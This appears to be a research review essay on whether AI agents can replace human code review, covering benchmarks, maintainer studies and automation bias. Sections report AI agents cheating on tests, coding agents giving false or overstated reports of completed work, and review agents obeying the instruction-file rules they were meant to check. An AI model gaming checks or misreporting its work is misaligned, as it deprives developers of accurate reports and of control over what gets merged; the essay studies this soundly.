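Monperrus claims that reviewers approve agents' code without really examining it, and that their approval therefore provides no real assurance. For the first claim, he cites a 2015 article about human reviewers at Microsoft, published a decade before agents were writing whole pull requests. The article may explain why careful review is hard, but it can't show how people review agents' code.

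Reviewers rubber-stamped code before AI agents existed. Kent Beck, who created the software method Extreme Programming, recalls feeling both relief and unease when colleagues approved his changes that way. He thinks review was already under strain before AI and that agents make it unworkable, because they write code faster than anyone can read it.

Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied did comment on a smaller share of their reviews over time. The typical reviewer continued to leave comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. With more reviews to do, reviewers probably read less carefully than before.

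However, reviewers don't seem to have gone easier on agents' code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. We would expect the opposite differences if reviewers were approving agents' code because it looked right. A better explanation is that they had too much code of all kinds to review.

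*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The median gap between these and pull requests with AI use was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests.

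In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the author. But the fact that people skip review isn't evidence that it fails when they do it.

If human reviews fail because people can't judge agents' code, then human review of high-risk changes is worthless too, and Monperrus's exceptions make little sense. If they fail because there are too many changes to read, giving people fewer could make their reviews useful again. The evidence so far fits the second explanation better, and it supports his proposal to send people only some of the changes more than it supports his claim that their approval means nothing.

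### Whether review still pays for itself

According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review and often wait more than a day for useful feedback on their own changes. He argues that review still takes as much time but is less useful, because agents find more of the bugs and leave fewer for a person to catch. He claims that reviewing routine changes is already not worth the time.

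The logic of this argument is sound, but the answer depends on numbers he doesn't have. Suppose agents have already checked 100 of the shop's changes, and a person then spends half an hour reviewing each one at £60 an hour, which costs £3,000 in total. If the person finds two bugs that the agents missed, and each would have cost the shop £500, the team has spent £3,000 to save £1,000. If one of the two would instead have exposed customers' addresses and cost £50,000, the same review would have saved £50,500.

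So the team needs to know how many bugs get past the agents, how many of those a person would catch, and how much damage they would do. Monperrus estimates none of these. The second is especially easy to get wrong, because the share of all bugs a reviewer finds doesn't show how many of the agents' missed bugs they would catch. Someone who finds only 20% of all bugs may still be worth paying if those are mostly bugs that agents can't find, like the broken promise about midnight.

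He also overstates how well agents do when he calls their reviews instantaneous and deterministic. Cloudflare's agent reviews are fast, but they take a few minutes, and language models can produce different reviews of the same code.

The criticisms of human review, even if they are all true, don't show that agent review is good enough. A team might instead respond to weak human review by making changes smaller, having people check the plan before the code is written, or giving reviewers more time. Crosley's *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* accepts much of Monperrus's paper but draws a distinction that the paper's title blurs. Agents may replace the person who reads line by line for defects without making review unnecessary. Anthropic's Claude Code team takes a similar view, though Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells automated review. Willison (2026) quotes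 the team calling whether a person read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong.

### What developers think causes what

Monperrus's premises are causal claims that many developers also make. In addition to counting reviews on GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues collected blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled the claims in the sample, and the researchers used them to build a map of 26 factors, such as how deeply people review and how secure the code is, with 67 links between them. Developers agree on the direction of most links, but disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, whether it makes code more or less secure, and whether rules about review make changes faster or slower.

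The map doesn't divide developers into camps, but many of the claims favour one side or the other.

| Subject | Claims in favour of handing review to agents | Claims in favour of keeping people |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Reviewers with too much to read start to skim, get tired and rubber-stamp | Rules that send people only the important changes keep waiting times short |
| Polished code | Tidy code lowers reviewers' guard, so they miss the bugs in it | Reviewers who distrust agents' code read more carefully and find more |
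| Agents as reviewers | With enough context, agents catch real defects within minutes | Agents miss bugs that only appear under heavy load, and raise false alarms |
| People's attention | Agents handle routine checks and free people to think about design | People who stop reading the lines stop understanding how the program behaves |

The findings in both columns can be true at once. Tidy code can make most reviewers less careful while a suspicious few read it more closely, and a review agent can find many real bugs while missing the worst one. Agarwal and colleagues think this is why simple counts keep giving conflicting results. In their account, the effect of agents depends largely on the reviewers' skill and how the team organises review.

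These are opinions from a biased sample. People who write about coding agents are often early adopters, some sell review tools, and language models may have written some of the posts. The sample includes a claim that CodeRabbit, a commercial tool, catches about 82% of bugs planted as a test, but that figure is a blog post's claim rather than a measurement. The researchers present their map as a theory for others to test.

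Many developers say they learn to review by reviewing, and come to understand a codebase by reading changes carefully. If they are right, shallow review leaves people with less skill and less knowledge of the code, which makes their next review shallower still. This would be a serious problem for Monperrus, who wants people to review only the riskiest and most unusual changes. Those are the hardest to judge, and the reviewers would have had little recent practice on ordinary changes and might no longer know the surrounding code.

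## How many bugs do review agents find, and which do they miss?

On CRBugBench, a benchmark made from bugs in real projects, the best review agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found 71.9% of the bugs in open-source code. Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, found 47.7%. Monperrus needed recall figures like these for his argument but didn't have them. Yang, He and colleagues, who report the results in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), built the benchmark at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and ran the models in Copilot's command-line tool.

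### How CRBugBench works

Most earlier benchmarks compare an agent's comments with the ones human reviewers left on the same change. Yang and colleagues object that human reviewers nitpick and overlook things, so an agent gets no credit for finding a real bug they missed. They instead built a benchmark from bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source GitHub projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company.

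Half of the open-source bugs are ones that a reviewer pointed out in a pull request and the author fixed before the merge. The other half were reported after the merge and fixed in a later pull request, so the researchers had to trace each bug back to the change that caused it. Suppose the online shop charges some customers for delivery when it shouldn't, and a developer fixes this in August by rewriting one line. The project's history shows that a pull request in May last changed that line, so the May pull request becomes the review task.

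This method can identify the wrong change, since the May pull request might only have reformatted the line. A language model discarded the cases where the change didn't seem to have introduced the bug. The researchers then checked 40 of the final bugs by hand and accepted 37 as real defects that a reviewer could have detected. If that rate holds across all the bugs, about one task in thirteen is faulty, and even a perfect reviewer would score below 100%.

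The agent gets the code as it stood before the pull request, the proposed changes, and the author's title and description. The researchers don't tell it that there is a bug to find. It lists its findings, most severe first, and three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. When the researchers judged 40 reviews themselves, their judgments matched the models' almost every time.

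The 71.9% figure is recall within five comments, the share of tasks in which the known bug was among the agent's first five findings. A bug listed sixth or later counts as a miss, on the assumption that a developer would lose patience and stop reading. The table averages the two halves of the open-source set, except where it gives them separately.

| Model | Findings per review | Recall, first finding only | Recall, first five | First five, bugs caught before merge | First five, bugs found after merge |
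|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 47.7% | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57.3% | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 71.9% | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Much of the progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 comes from reporting more findings. If only the first finding counted, the gain would be 6 percentage points instead of 24. Opus 4.6 usually reported about two of the five findings allowed. The extra findings are an improvement because they include real bugs, but someone has to read them. Longer lists don't explain all of the progress. When Yang and colleagues told Opus 4.8 to be more comprehensive, it listed nearly five findings and its recall rose by 5.8 points, but it was still well behind Opus 5.

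### What the 79.6% and 64.2% mean

Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Although that score looks high, about one in five of those bugs would have got past review if the projects had replaced their reviewers with Opus 5.

Opus 5 would have flagged 64.2% of the bugs that got through whatever review the change received, so an agent can clearly add something to a team's existing process. How much it adds to careful human review is harder to tell, because the researchers didn't require that anyone had commented on these pull requests. Some of the bugs may have escaped a reviewer who read every line, but others may have been in changes that nobody reviewed.

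Yang and colleagues write that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent catches 71.9%, and the two together catch 82.1%. The 50% is a result of the benchmark's design, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs that they had missed. The 82.1% is the average of 100% for the bugs people caught and 64.2% for the agent on the bugs people missed.

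To compare Opus 5 with a team's reviewers, we would need to know how many bugs those reviewers catch. If they catch 80 out of every 100, the benchmark's two rates imply that Opus 5 would catch about 77, slightly fewer. If they catch only 30, Opus 5 would catch about 69, far more. CRBugBench doesn't show which of these teams is typical, and it doesn't include bugs that nobody has noticed.

The same problem also affects the paper's finding that people are better at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. If a severe bug slips through review, it will probably break something and someone will report it, but a confusing function may annoy developers for years without a bug report. The after-merge half should therefore contain many severe bugs and few maintainability problems, whatever the reviewers' abilities.

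Some direct evidence comes from older models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues, in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a model made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone.

### False alarms

CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, which is a serious omission for a developer deciding whether to read the reviews. Opus 5 makes about six findings per review, but the benchmark checks for only one bug. The other five could be real bugs that nobody recorded, trivial remarks or mistakes, and none of them lowers the score. Every task also contains a bug, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent objects to a change that is fine.

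The tests that do count false alarms give very different results. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites two figures for precision, the share of an agent's findings that are right. Precision was about 5% on a benchmark called CR-Bench when agents aimed for high recall, and a reported 75% or so for BitsAI-CR, an industrial system. Some of this gap must come from what each test counts as right. A benchmark that accepts only recorded bugs will mark a correct but unrecorded finding as false, while a company can ask its developers whether the finding is correct.

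*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoids this difficulty by asking the reviewer only to accept or reject each change. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI to review every code submission. The study used 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Stronger tests and a manual check showed that 35 were correct and 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each fix at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

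The reviewers rarely rejected good code. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, they wrongly rejected it in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%. But even the best combination, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong fixes, and the same model at low effort accepted 67%. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original issue may not have required what the failing test checked, so accepting some of them was arguably fair.

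This looks much worse than Opus 5's result on CRBugBench, but the two tests differ in many ways. Shen and colleagues chose incorrect fixes that had already passed one set of tests. Their reviewers also had to commit to a rejection, whereas a CRBugBench agent can get full credit for a doubtful point it ranks fourth. The Opus 5.5 reviews cost an average of 9 cents each, compared with $2.97 for Opus 5 on CRBugBench, so a team buying nine-cent reviews shouldn't expect 72% recall.

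### Which bugs agents miss

Yang and colleagues ran ten models on the open-source tasks and estimated how each feature of a change affects the odds of catching its bug, holding the other features constant. The last column of the table shows what each odds ratio means for a bug that an agent would otherwise have a 72% chance of finding.

| What is different | Odds multiplied by | A 72% chance becomes |
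|---|---|---|
| The change is much larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 60% |
| The change mixes more kinds of work, such as code, tests and settings | 0.80 | 67% |
| The change is itself a bug fix, not a new feature | 0.52 | 57% |
| The bug makes the program harder to use, but it still works | 0.45 | 54% |
| The bug is of medium or low severity | 0.52 | 57% |
| The changed lines alone don't reveal the bug | 0.38 | 50% |

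Bug fixes may be hard to review because the agent mainly checks whether the fix works and checks less for what else it breaks. Codebase size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the size of the change.

The last row matters most. Some bugs are visible in the changed lines, like a "less than" sign that should be "greater than". To find others, a reviewer has to read another file, know how an outside library behaves, or run the program. The discount code that expired at midnight in London is an extreme case because no file recorded the promise.

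Review agents almost always open the right file, but they often miss the bug in it. Across six of the strongest models, agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported a problem in that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. So of every 100 runs, agents never opened the file in about 4, opened it but reported nothing there in 15, and reported only a different problem in it in 24. Better search would help with only the first 4. Opus 5 reported a problem in the file much more often, in 91.9% of runs, and identified the bug in 75%.

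One likely reason is that agents mostly review by reading. Searching and reading took up 75% of their steps, and running code took up 8%. Running the code can reveal problems that reading wouldn't. On a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them, and found that it recognised livestreams on only two of nine pages. Half of Opus 5's runs were still going after 35 steps, compared with 17 steps for its main competitor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

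Review agents also accept what a change's author has written. In a change to Selenium, a tool that automates web browsers, a condition in the code was wrong, but a comment beside it and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do, and every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. This is worrying for write-and-review loops, in which the agent that made the mistake usually writes the description as well. A confident description can mislead human reviewers too, but a colleague who knows the project can check it against that knowledge.

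### The drop on private code

Recall fell by up to 25.5% when the agents reviewed the company's private code. Yang and colleagues don't say whether this is a relative fall or one in percentage points, but it is probably in points, because their other "%" gains match differences in points in their tables. They also don't name the model with the largest drop. If it was Opus 5, its recall fell from 72% to about 46%, or to about 54% if the fall was relative. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that recall on its own code will be close to 72%.

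The private codebases are hard to review because of their size and the context needed to find their bugs. They average over 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in open source. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or the running program.

That difference accounts for only 20% of the gap, according to the researchers' adjustment. Training data could explain some of the remainder. The open-source bugs and their fixes were public, in some cases for years, and deleting the later history from an agent's copy doesn't remove what the model has already learned. The private code can't have been in the training data. But remembering a fix doesn't always help a reviewer. In an exploratory analysis by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 was more likely to accept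 wrong fixes for issues whose official solution it seemed to remember.

### What a second review agent adds

Adding a second review agent to one with a recall of 72% helps only if the two miss different bugs. Suppose each agent misses 28.1% of bugs. Out of 1,000 bugs, the first agent misses 281. If the second agent's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 202 of those, and 79 bugs (about 8%) escape. If it misses exactly the same bugs, all 281 (28%) escape.

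Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between the two agents' misses, ρ, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they coincide. If each agent misses a share m of the bugs, the share that escapes both is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 0.281 and ρ at 0.5, about 18% of bugs escape.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family make strongly correlated errors, because they share training data and a reviewer without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself. But errors can be correlated even without shared weaknesses, because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose an agent finds 96% of the easy half of the bugs and 48% of the hard half, for an average of 72%. If a second agent has the same detection rates and succeeds or fails independently on each bug, both agents miss about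 14% of the bugs. They would miss only 8% if all bugs were equally hard to find. The figure is higher because most of the bugs the first agent misses are hard ones, which the second will often miss too.

On CRBugBench, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in a single review. If repeated reviews missed bugs independently, three would find about 92% between them. When Yang and colleagues pooled three of its reviews, they found only 60.8%, and five found 62.0%. Pooling one review each from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 59.8%, so mixing models worked no better than repeating one. Pooling may have lost some correct findings, because another agent merged the reviews and chose which findings to put first. But even the first ten findings from three pooled GPT-5.6 Sol reviews covered only 64% of the bugs. Asking one agent for a more comprehensive list worked better than pooling five reviews,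 and cost slightly less than a single ordinary review.

Another benchmark, c-CRAB, turns human reviewers' comments into tests that a good review should help an agent pass. According to Yang, He and Zhou, individual tools scored between 20% and 32%, and four tools together scored 41.5%. If their results had been independent, the four would have scored at least 59% together, even with each scoring only 20% alone. In both benchmarks, the gain from extra reviewers is much closer to what we would expect if their findings fully overlapped than if they were independent.

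*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives somewhat better support for using different models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents written by a Claude model, only ten of which were code. He measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, and reviews by different models by 37% to 46%. For comparison, two independent reviewers who each found 40% of the errors would overlap by 25%. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%.

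The mixed pair's result doesn't prove that variety helped, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song is also the sole author of an unreviewed paper, and he excluded one set of results after finding most of its text in the script that was only supposed to save it. He is open about this, but it's a reason not to rely on his exact figures.

Review by a different model can even make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems, then asked a reviewer to return either the original solution or a corrected one without running the code. These are small, self-contained programs, so the results may not carry over to large projects.

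| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

In this experiment, the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13 that had worked, while Claude repaired 3 and broke 3 when it reviewed its own. The best combination of two different models did slightly worse than Claude writing alone and cost about twice as much.

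Evidence from outside code review suggests that better models won't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Song reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

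Monperrus accepts that shared blind spots are also a risk in security, and different models do write similar flaws. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), 9 of the 17 types of vulnerability appeared in code from all three models. But a model can often recognise a flaw it wrote. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security problems in 89 pieces of their own code with mathematically proven vulnerabilities. They flagged 70 and missed 19, or 21.3%. This is an easy version of the task, because the models were told to look for security problems and every piece of code had one. The result also doesn't show how often they would have flagged safe code.

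Detection totals don't show how often reviewers miss the same bugs. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, three models detected 46, 44 and 45 of the same 56 vulnerabilities. All three could have missed the same 10, or each vulnerability could have been detected by at least one model. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub's public records can't show the overlap either, because they rarely identify which model wrote or reviewed a change and don't list the bugs it contained.

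Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If all the agents must agree, as Monperrus proposes, any one of them can block a change. If three reviewers each reject 9% of correct changes, and their mistakes are independent, about 25% of correct changes get at least one rejection. Reviewers with independent mistakes are more likely to catch bugs the others miss, but together they also reject more correct changes than reviewers who make the same mistakes.

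### When people read the agent's review

Teams that keep human reviewers often have them start from an agent's review. Yang and colleagues report that in a controlled study by Tufano and colleagues (2025), expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They also didn't save time or feel more confident. The AI reviews changed what they focused on, and Kamalı and colleagues think such help can draw reviewers towards the easier problems.

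In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (Cihan et al., 2025), developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant. Pull requests took longer to close on average with automated review, possibly because the comments created extra work or because developers were fixing problems they would otherwise have missed.

Both studies predate the models in CRBugBench, and an agent that finds 64% of the bugs that escaped earlier review could well be more useful to an expert. However, the controlled study, unlike CRBugBench, measured what people find when they have the agent's list in front of them. The 82.1% that Yang and colleagues give for people and agents together holds only if reviewers still catch everything they caught before. If the list draws their attention elsewhere, the real figure will be lower.

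### Instruction files

Agents do worst at reviewing changes to their own instructions. Many projects now include files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tell coding agents how to build the program, which conventions to follow and which files to leave alone. A wrong rule in one of these files can affect everything an agent does afterwards, and tests won't catch it.

Yang, He and Zhou examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 popular projects. Only 792 (27.6%) received a comment that raised a real concern about the instructions. Another 949 had reviews that didn't mention the instructions, often because they were part of a larger change and the reviewers were looking at the code.

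The researchers then collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and checked that they were well founded. They ran three agents' standard review commands on the same pull requests, with the full codebase available. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the human concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%, and together they raised 6.9%. The agents found mostly different concerns. If their findings had been independent, they would still have raised only about 8% together, so the total was low mainly because each agent missed over 96% of the concerns.

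People most often complained that something was missing, such as a command the agent would need. They also questioned whether a rule should exist. The three agents raised one of the 146 concerns about trivial rules, and none of the 38 about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project. In one case, OpenCode praised a passage that a person had flagged for mentioning a nonexistent directory.

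These figures probably make agents look worse than they are. The models were less capable than Opus 5, and almost a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters. A standard review command is also mainly meant to find bugs in code. More importantly, the study doesn't report how many of one person's concerns a second person would have raised. Reviewers could raise many different concerns about what a set of instructions should include, and two people might share only a few. The agents also got no credit for valid concerns that no human had raised.

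Still, the missed concerns were more than matters of taste. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent raised. These files also pose a specific problem, because a coding agent loads a project's instructions before it starts work. An agent reviewing a change to those instructions may already be following the new version. Yang, He and Zhou found several cases in which the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to check.

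## Why does work that only looks finished get accepted?

Work that looks finished usually has some real evidence behind it. The program runs, the tests pass, and the agent's summary is clear and confident. All of that can be true of a change that nobody should merge. The online shop could run into this in four ways:

1. The code runs but solves the wrong problem. Customers complain that they get two confirmation emails. The agent adds `if minutes_since_last_email < 5: return`, and the second email stops. But the emails came in pairs because a double click on "Pay" placed two orders. The shop still charges those customers twice, and now they are less likely to notice.
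2. The code passes tests that miss the fault. The agent calculates a product's average rating with `sum(ratings) / len(ratings)` and tests it on a product with three ratings. A new product has none, so the program tries to divide by zero and the page crashes.
3. The code works, but the project's maintainers (the people responsible for its code) wouldn't accept it. The agent needs to add tax on a new page and writes `price * 1.2`, although the shop already has a function called `add_tax`. The totals are right until the tax rate changes and somebody updates only the function.
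4. The agent's summary claims a check that nobody made. The agent runs the tests and they pass. It then renames a variable, misses one of the places that use it, and reports that all tests pass. That was true of the version before the last edit.

Only the rating bug is clear from the changed lines alone. To catch the others, a reviewer would have to check the cause of the complaint, the cases the test leaves out, the rest of the codebase, and the order of the agent's steps.

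### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, published the most direct measurement of how much maintainers' judgments differ from test results (METR, 2026). It studied patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind much of Monperrus's case. Epoch AI explains that a patch succeeds on this benchmark if the tests that failed before the fix now pass and the others still pass, however the code is written.

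METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers either accepted each one or requested changes. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them which ones these were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, and METR scored the models against that baseline. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

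After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automated tests did. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, maintainers accepted only about a third to a half of those patches.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor (for instance, wordy or inconsistent with the project's standards). The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without really fixing the issue. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

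METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On these issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests determined success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

The study has some bias in each direction. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer objects. METR thinks better prompts might fix many of the problems and doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. But it told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The issues were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. The newest model in the study is about a year old, so the rates may well be different now. METR found some sign that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than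 test scores, but this depended on which models it included.

Larger tasks leave more room for this kind of failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers. Each agent had $3,000 of model use, access to powerful processors, and five days, later extended to six. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

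The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset two complete papers. The authors still rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. One grader, Viet Nguyen, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no such signal exists.

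Neither agent had hidden or misrepresented its data to get a better result, so work can fall this far short without deception. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

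Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and each had already answered the question in his own way. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Most software tasks are less open-ended than research, so a developer asking for a date fix needn't expect results this bad. The risk is greater when a task includes deciding what counts as a solution.

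### Satisfying the check instead of the task

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it treated cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up.

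| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | About 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The middle one has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate won't carry over directly to a company's own projects. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

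The spread matters more here than any one figure, because the same attempts by the same model give a horizon over 20 times longer if the scorer accepts every pass at face value. A write-and-review loop that stops when its tests pass also accepts passes at face value, unless something in the loop checks how the agent achieved them. Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem if the agent can get around those too.

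### Reports of work that wasn't done

Developers who give an agent a long task usually come back to a report, which they use to decide what to check more closely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 such reports from real developer-agent conversations with the record of what each agent had done. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported.

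In one conversation, a user's program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before the program needs them. The new code split the set-up instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk began with one, so the code ran without reporting an error but created no tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

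A coding agent can report that work is finished when it isn't, even after being asked to check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who told an agent to verify every item of a task again and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that 10 out of 10 items were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column it needed.

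The 37% covers reports with any unsupported claim about the work, whether an invented test run or a mistaken explanation of why something failed. A single such claim is enough for Yang and colleagues to count a long report. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of agent time.

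*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used a narrower definition and found a much lower rate. It counted only runs in which an agent declared its work verified without having run a relevant check after its last edit. This happened in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) under one set-up and 32 of 510 (about 6%) under another. An AI assistant with access to the overall results made these judgments, so they weren't independent. Still, the comparison suggests that outright false claims of verification are much rarer than loose or overconfident ones.

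An agent's report seems more believable when it admits failure than when it claims success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. In some of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form, like the shop's renamed variable.

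The evidence needed to catch a false report is often in a log that few people read. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points better than asking the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to look for unfaithful claims. The researchers scored it against their own labels, so other teams should expect somewhat lower scores. Even a perfect detector would only establish that the report was honest. The agent that suppressed the second email could describe its work accurately, and customers would still be paying twice.

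### Why reviewers let it through

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount signs that it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found it in fields including aviation and medical diagnosis. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A row of green ticks beside a pull request makes the second error more likely, because a reviewer who sees no failed tests has little reason to check how the code handles products without ratings.

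That is an inference from other fields, and there are fewer experiments on code review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of the most relevant, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. They varied how complex the code was and whether the label named a human or an AI author. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but the label made no detectable difference. Complexity and length are different, but both make a change harder to check.

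*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) also found that an AI label had little effect on reviewers. Each of 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained between two and four planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied the author's job title and a note about whether the author had used AI. The note didn't measurably change how engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a senior colleague.

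Comments were optional at first, but some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. Butler and colleagues don't report how many bugs people found, and a volunteer in an experiment has less reason to be careful than someone whose own product is at stake. But the result for job titles shows how readily reviewers use a sign of quality that has nothing to do with the code.

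Rahman and colleagues also describe two smaller experiments on people writing or repairing code. In Perry and colleagues' experiment with 47 participants, those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. In the other, Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that the code they were working on came from a language model, which led them to check it more in some respects and do better. So knowing where code came from may help someone who has to work on it, but there is little sign that a label alone makes busy reviewers more careful.

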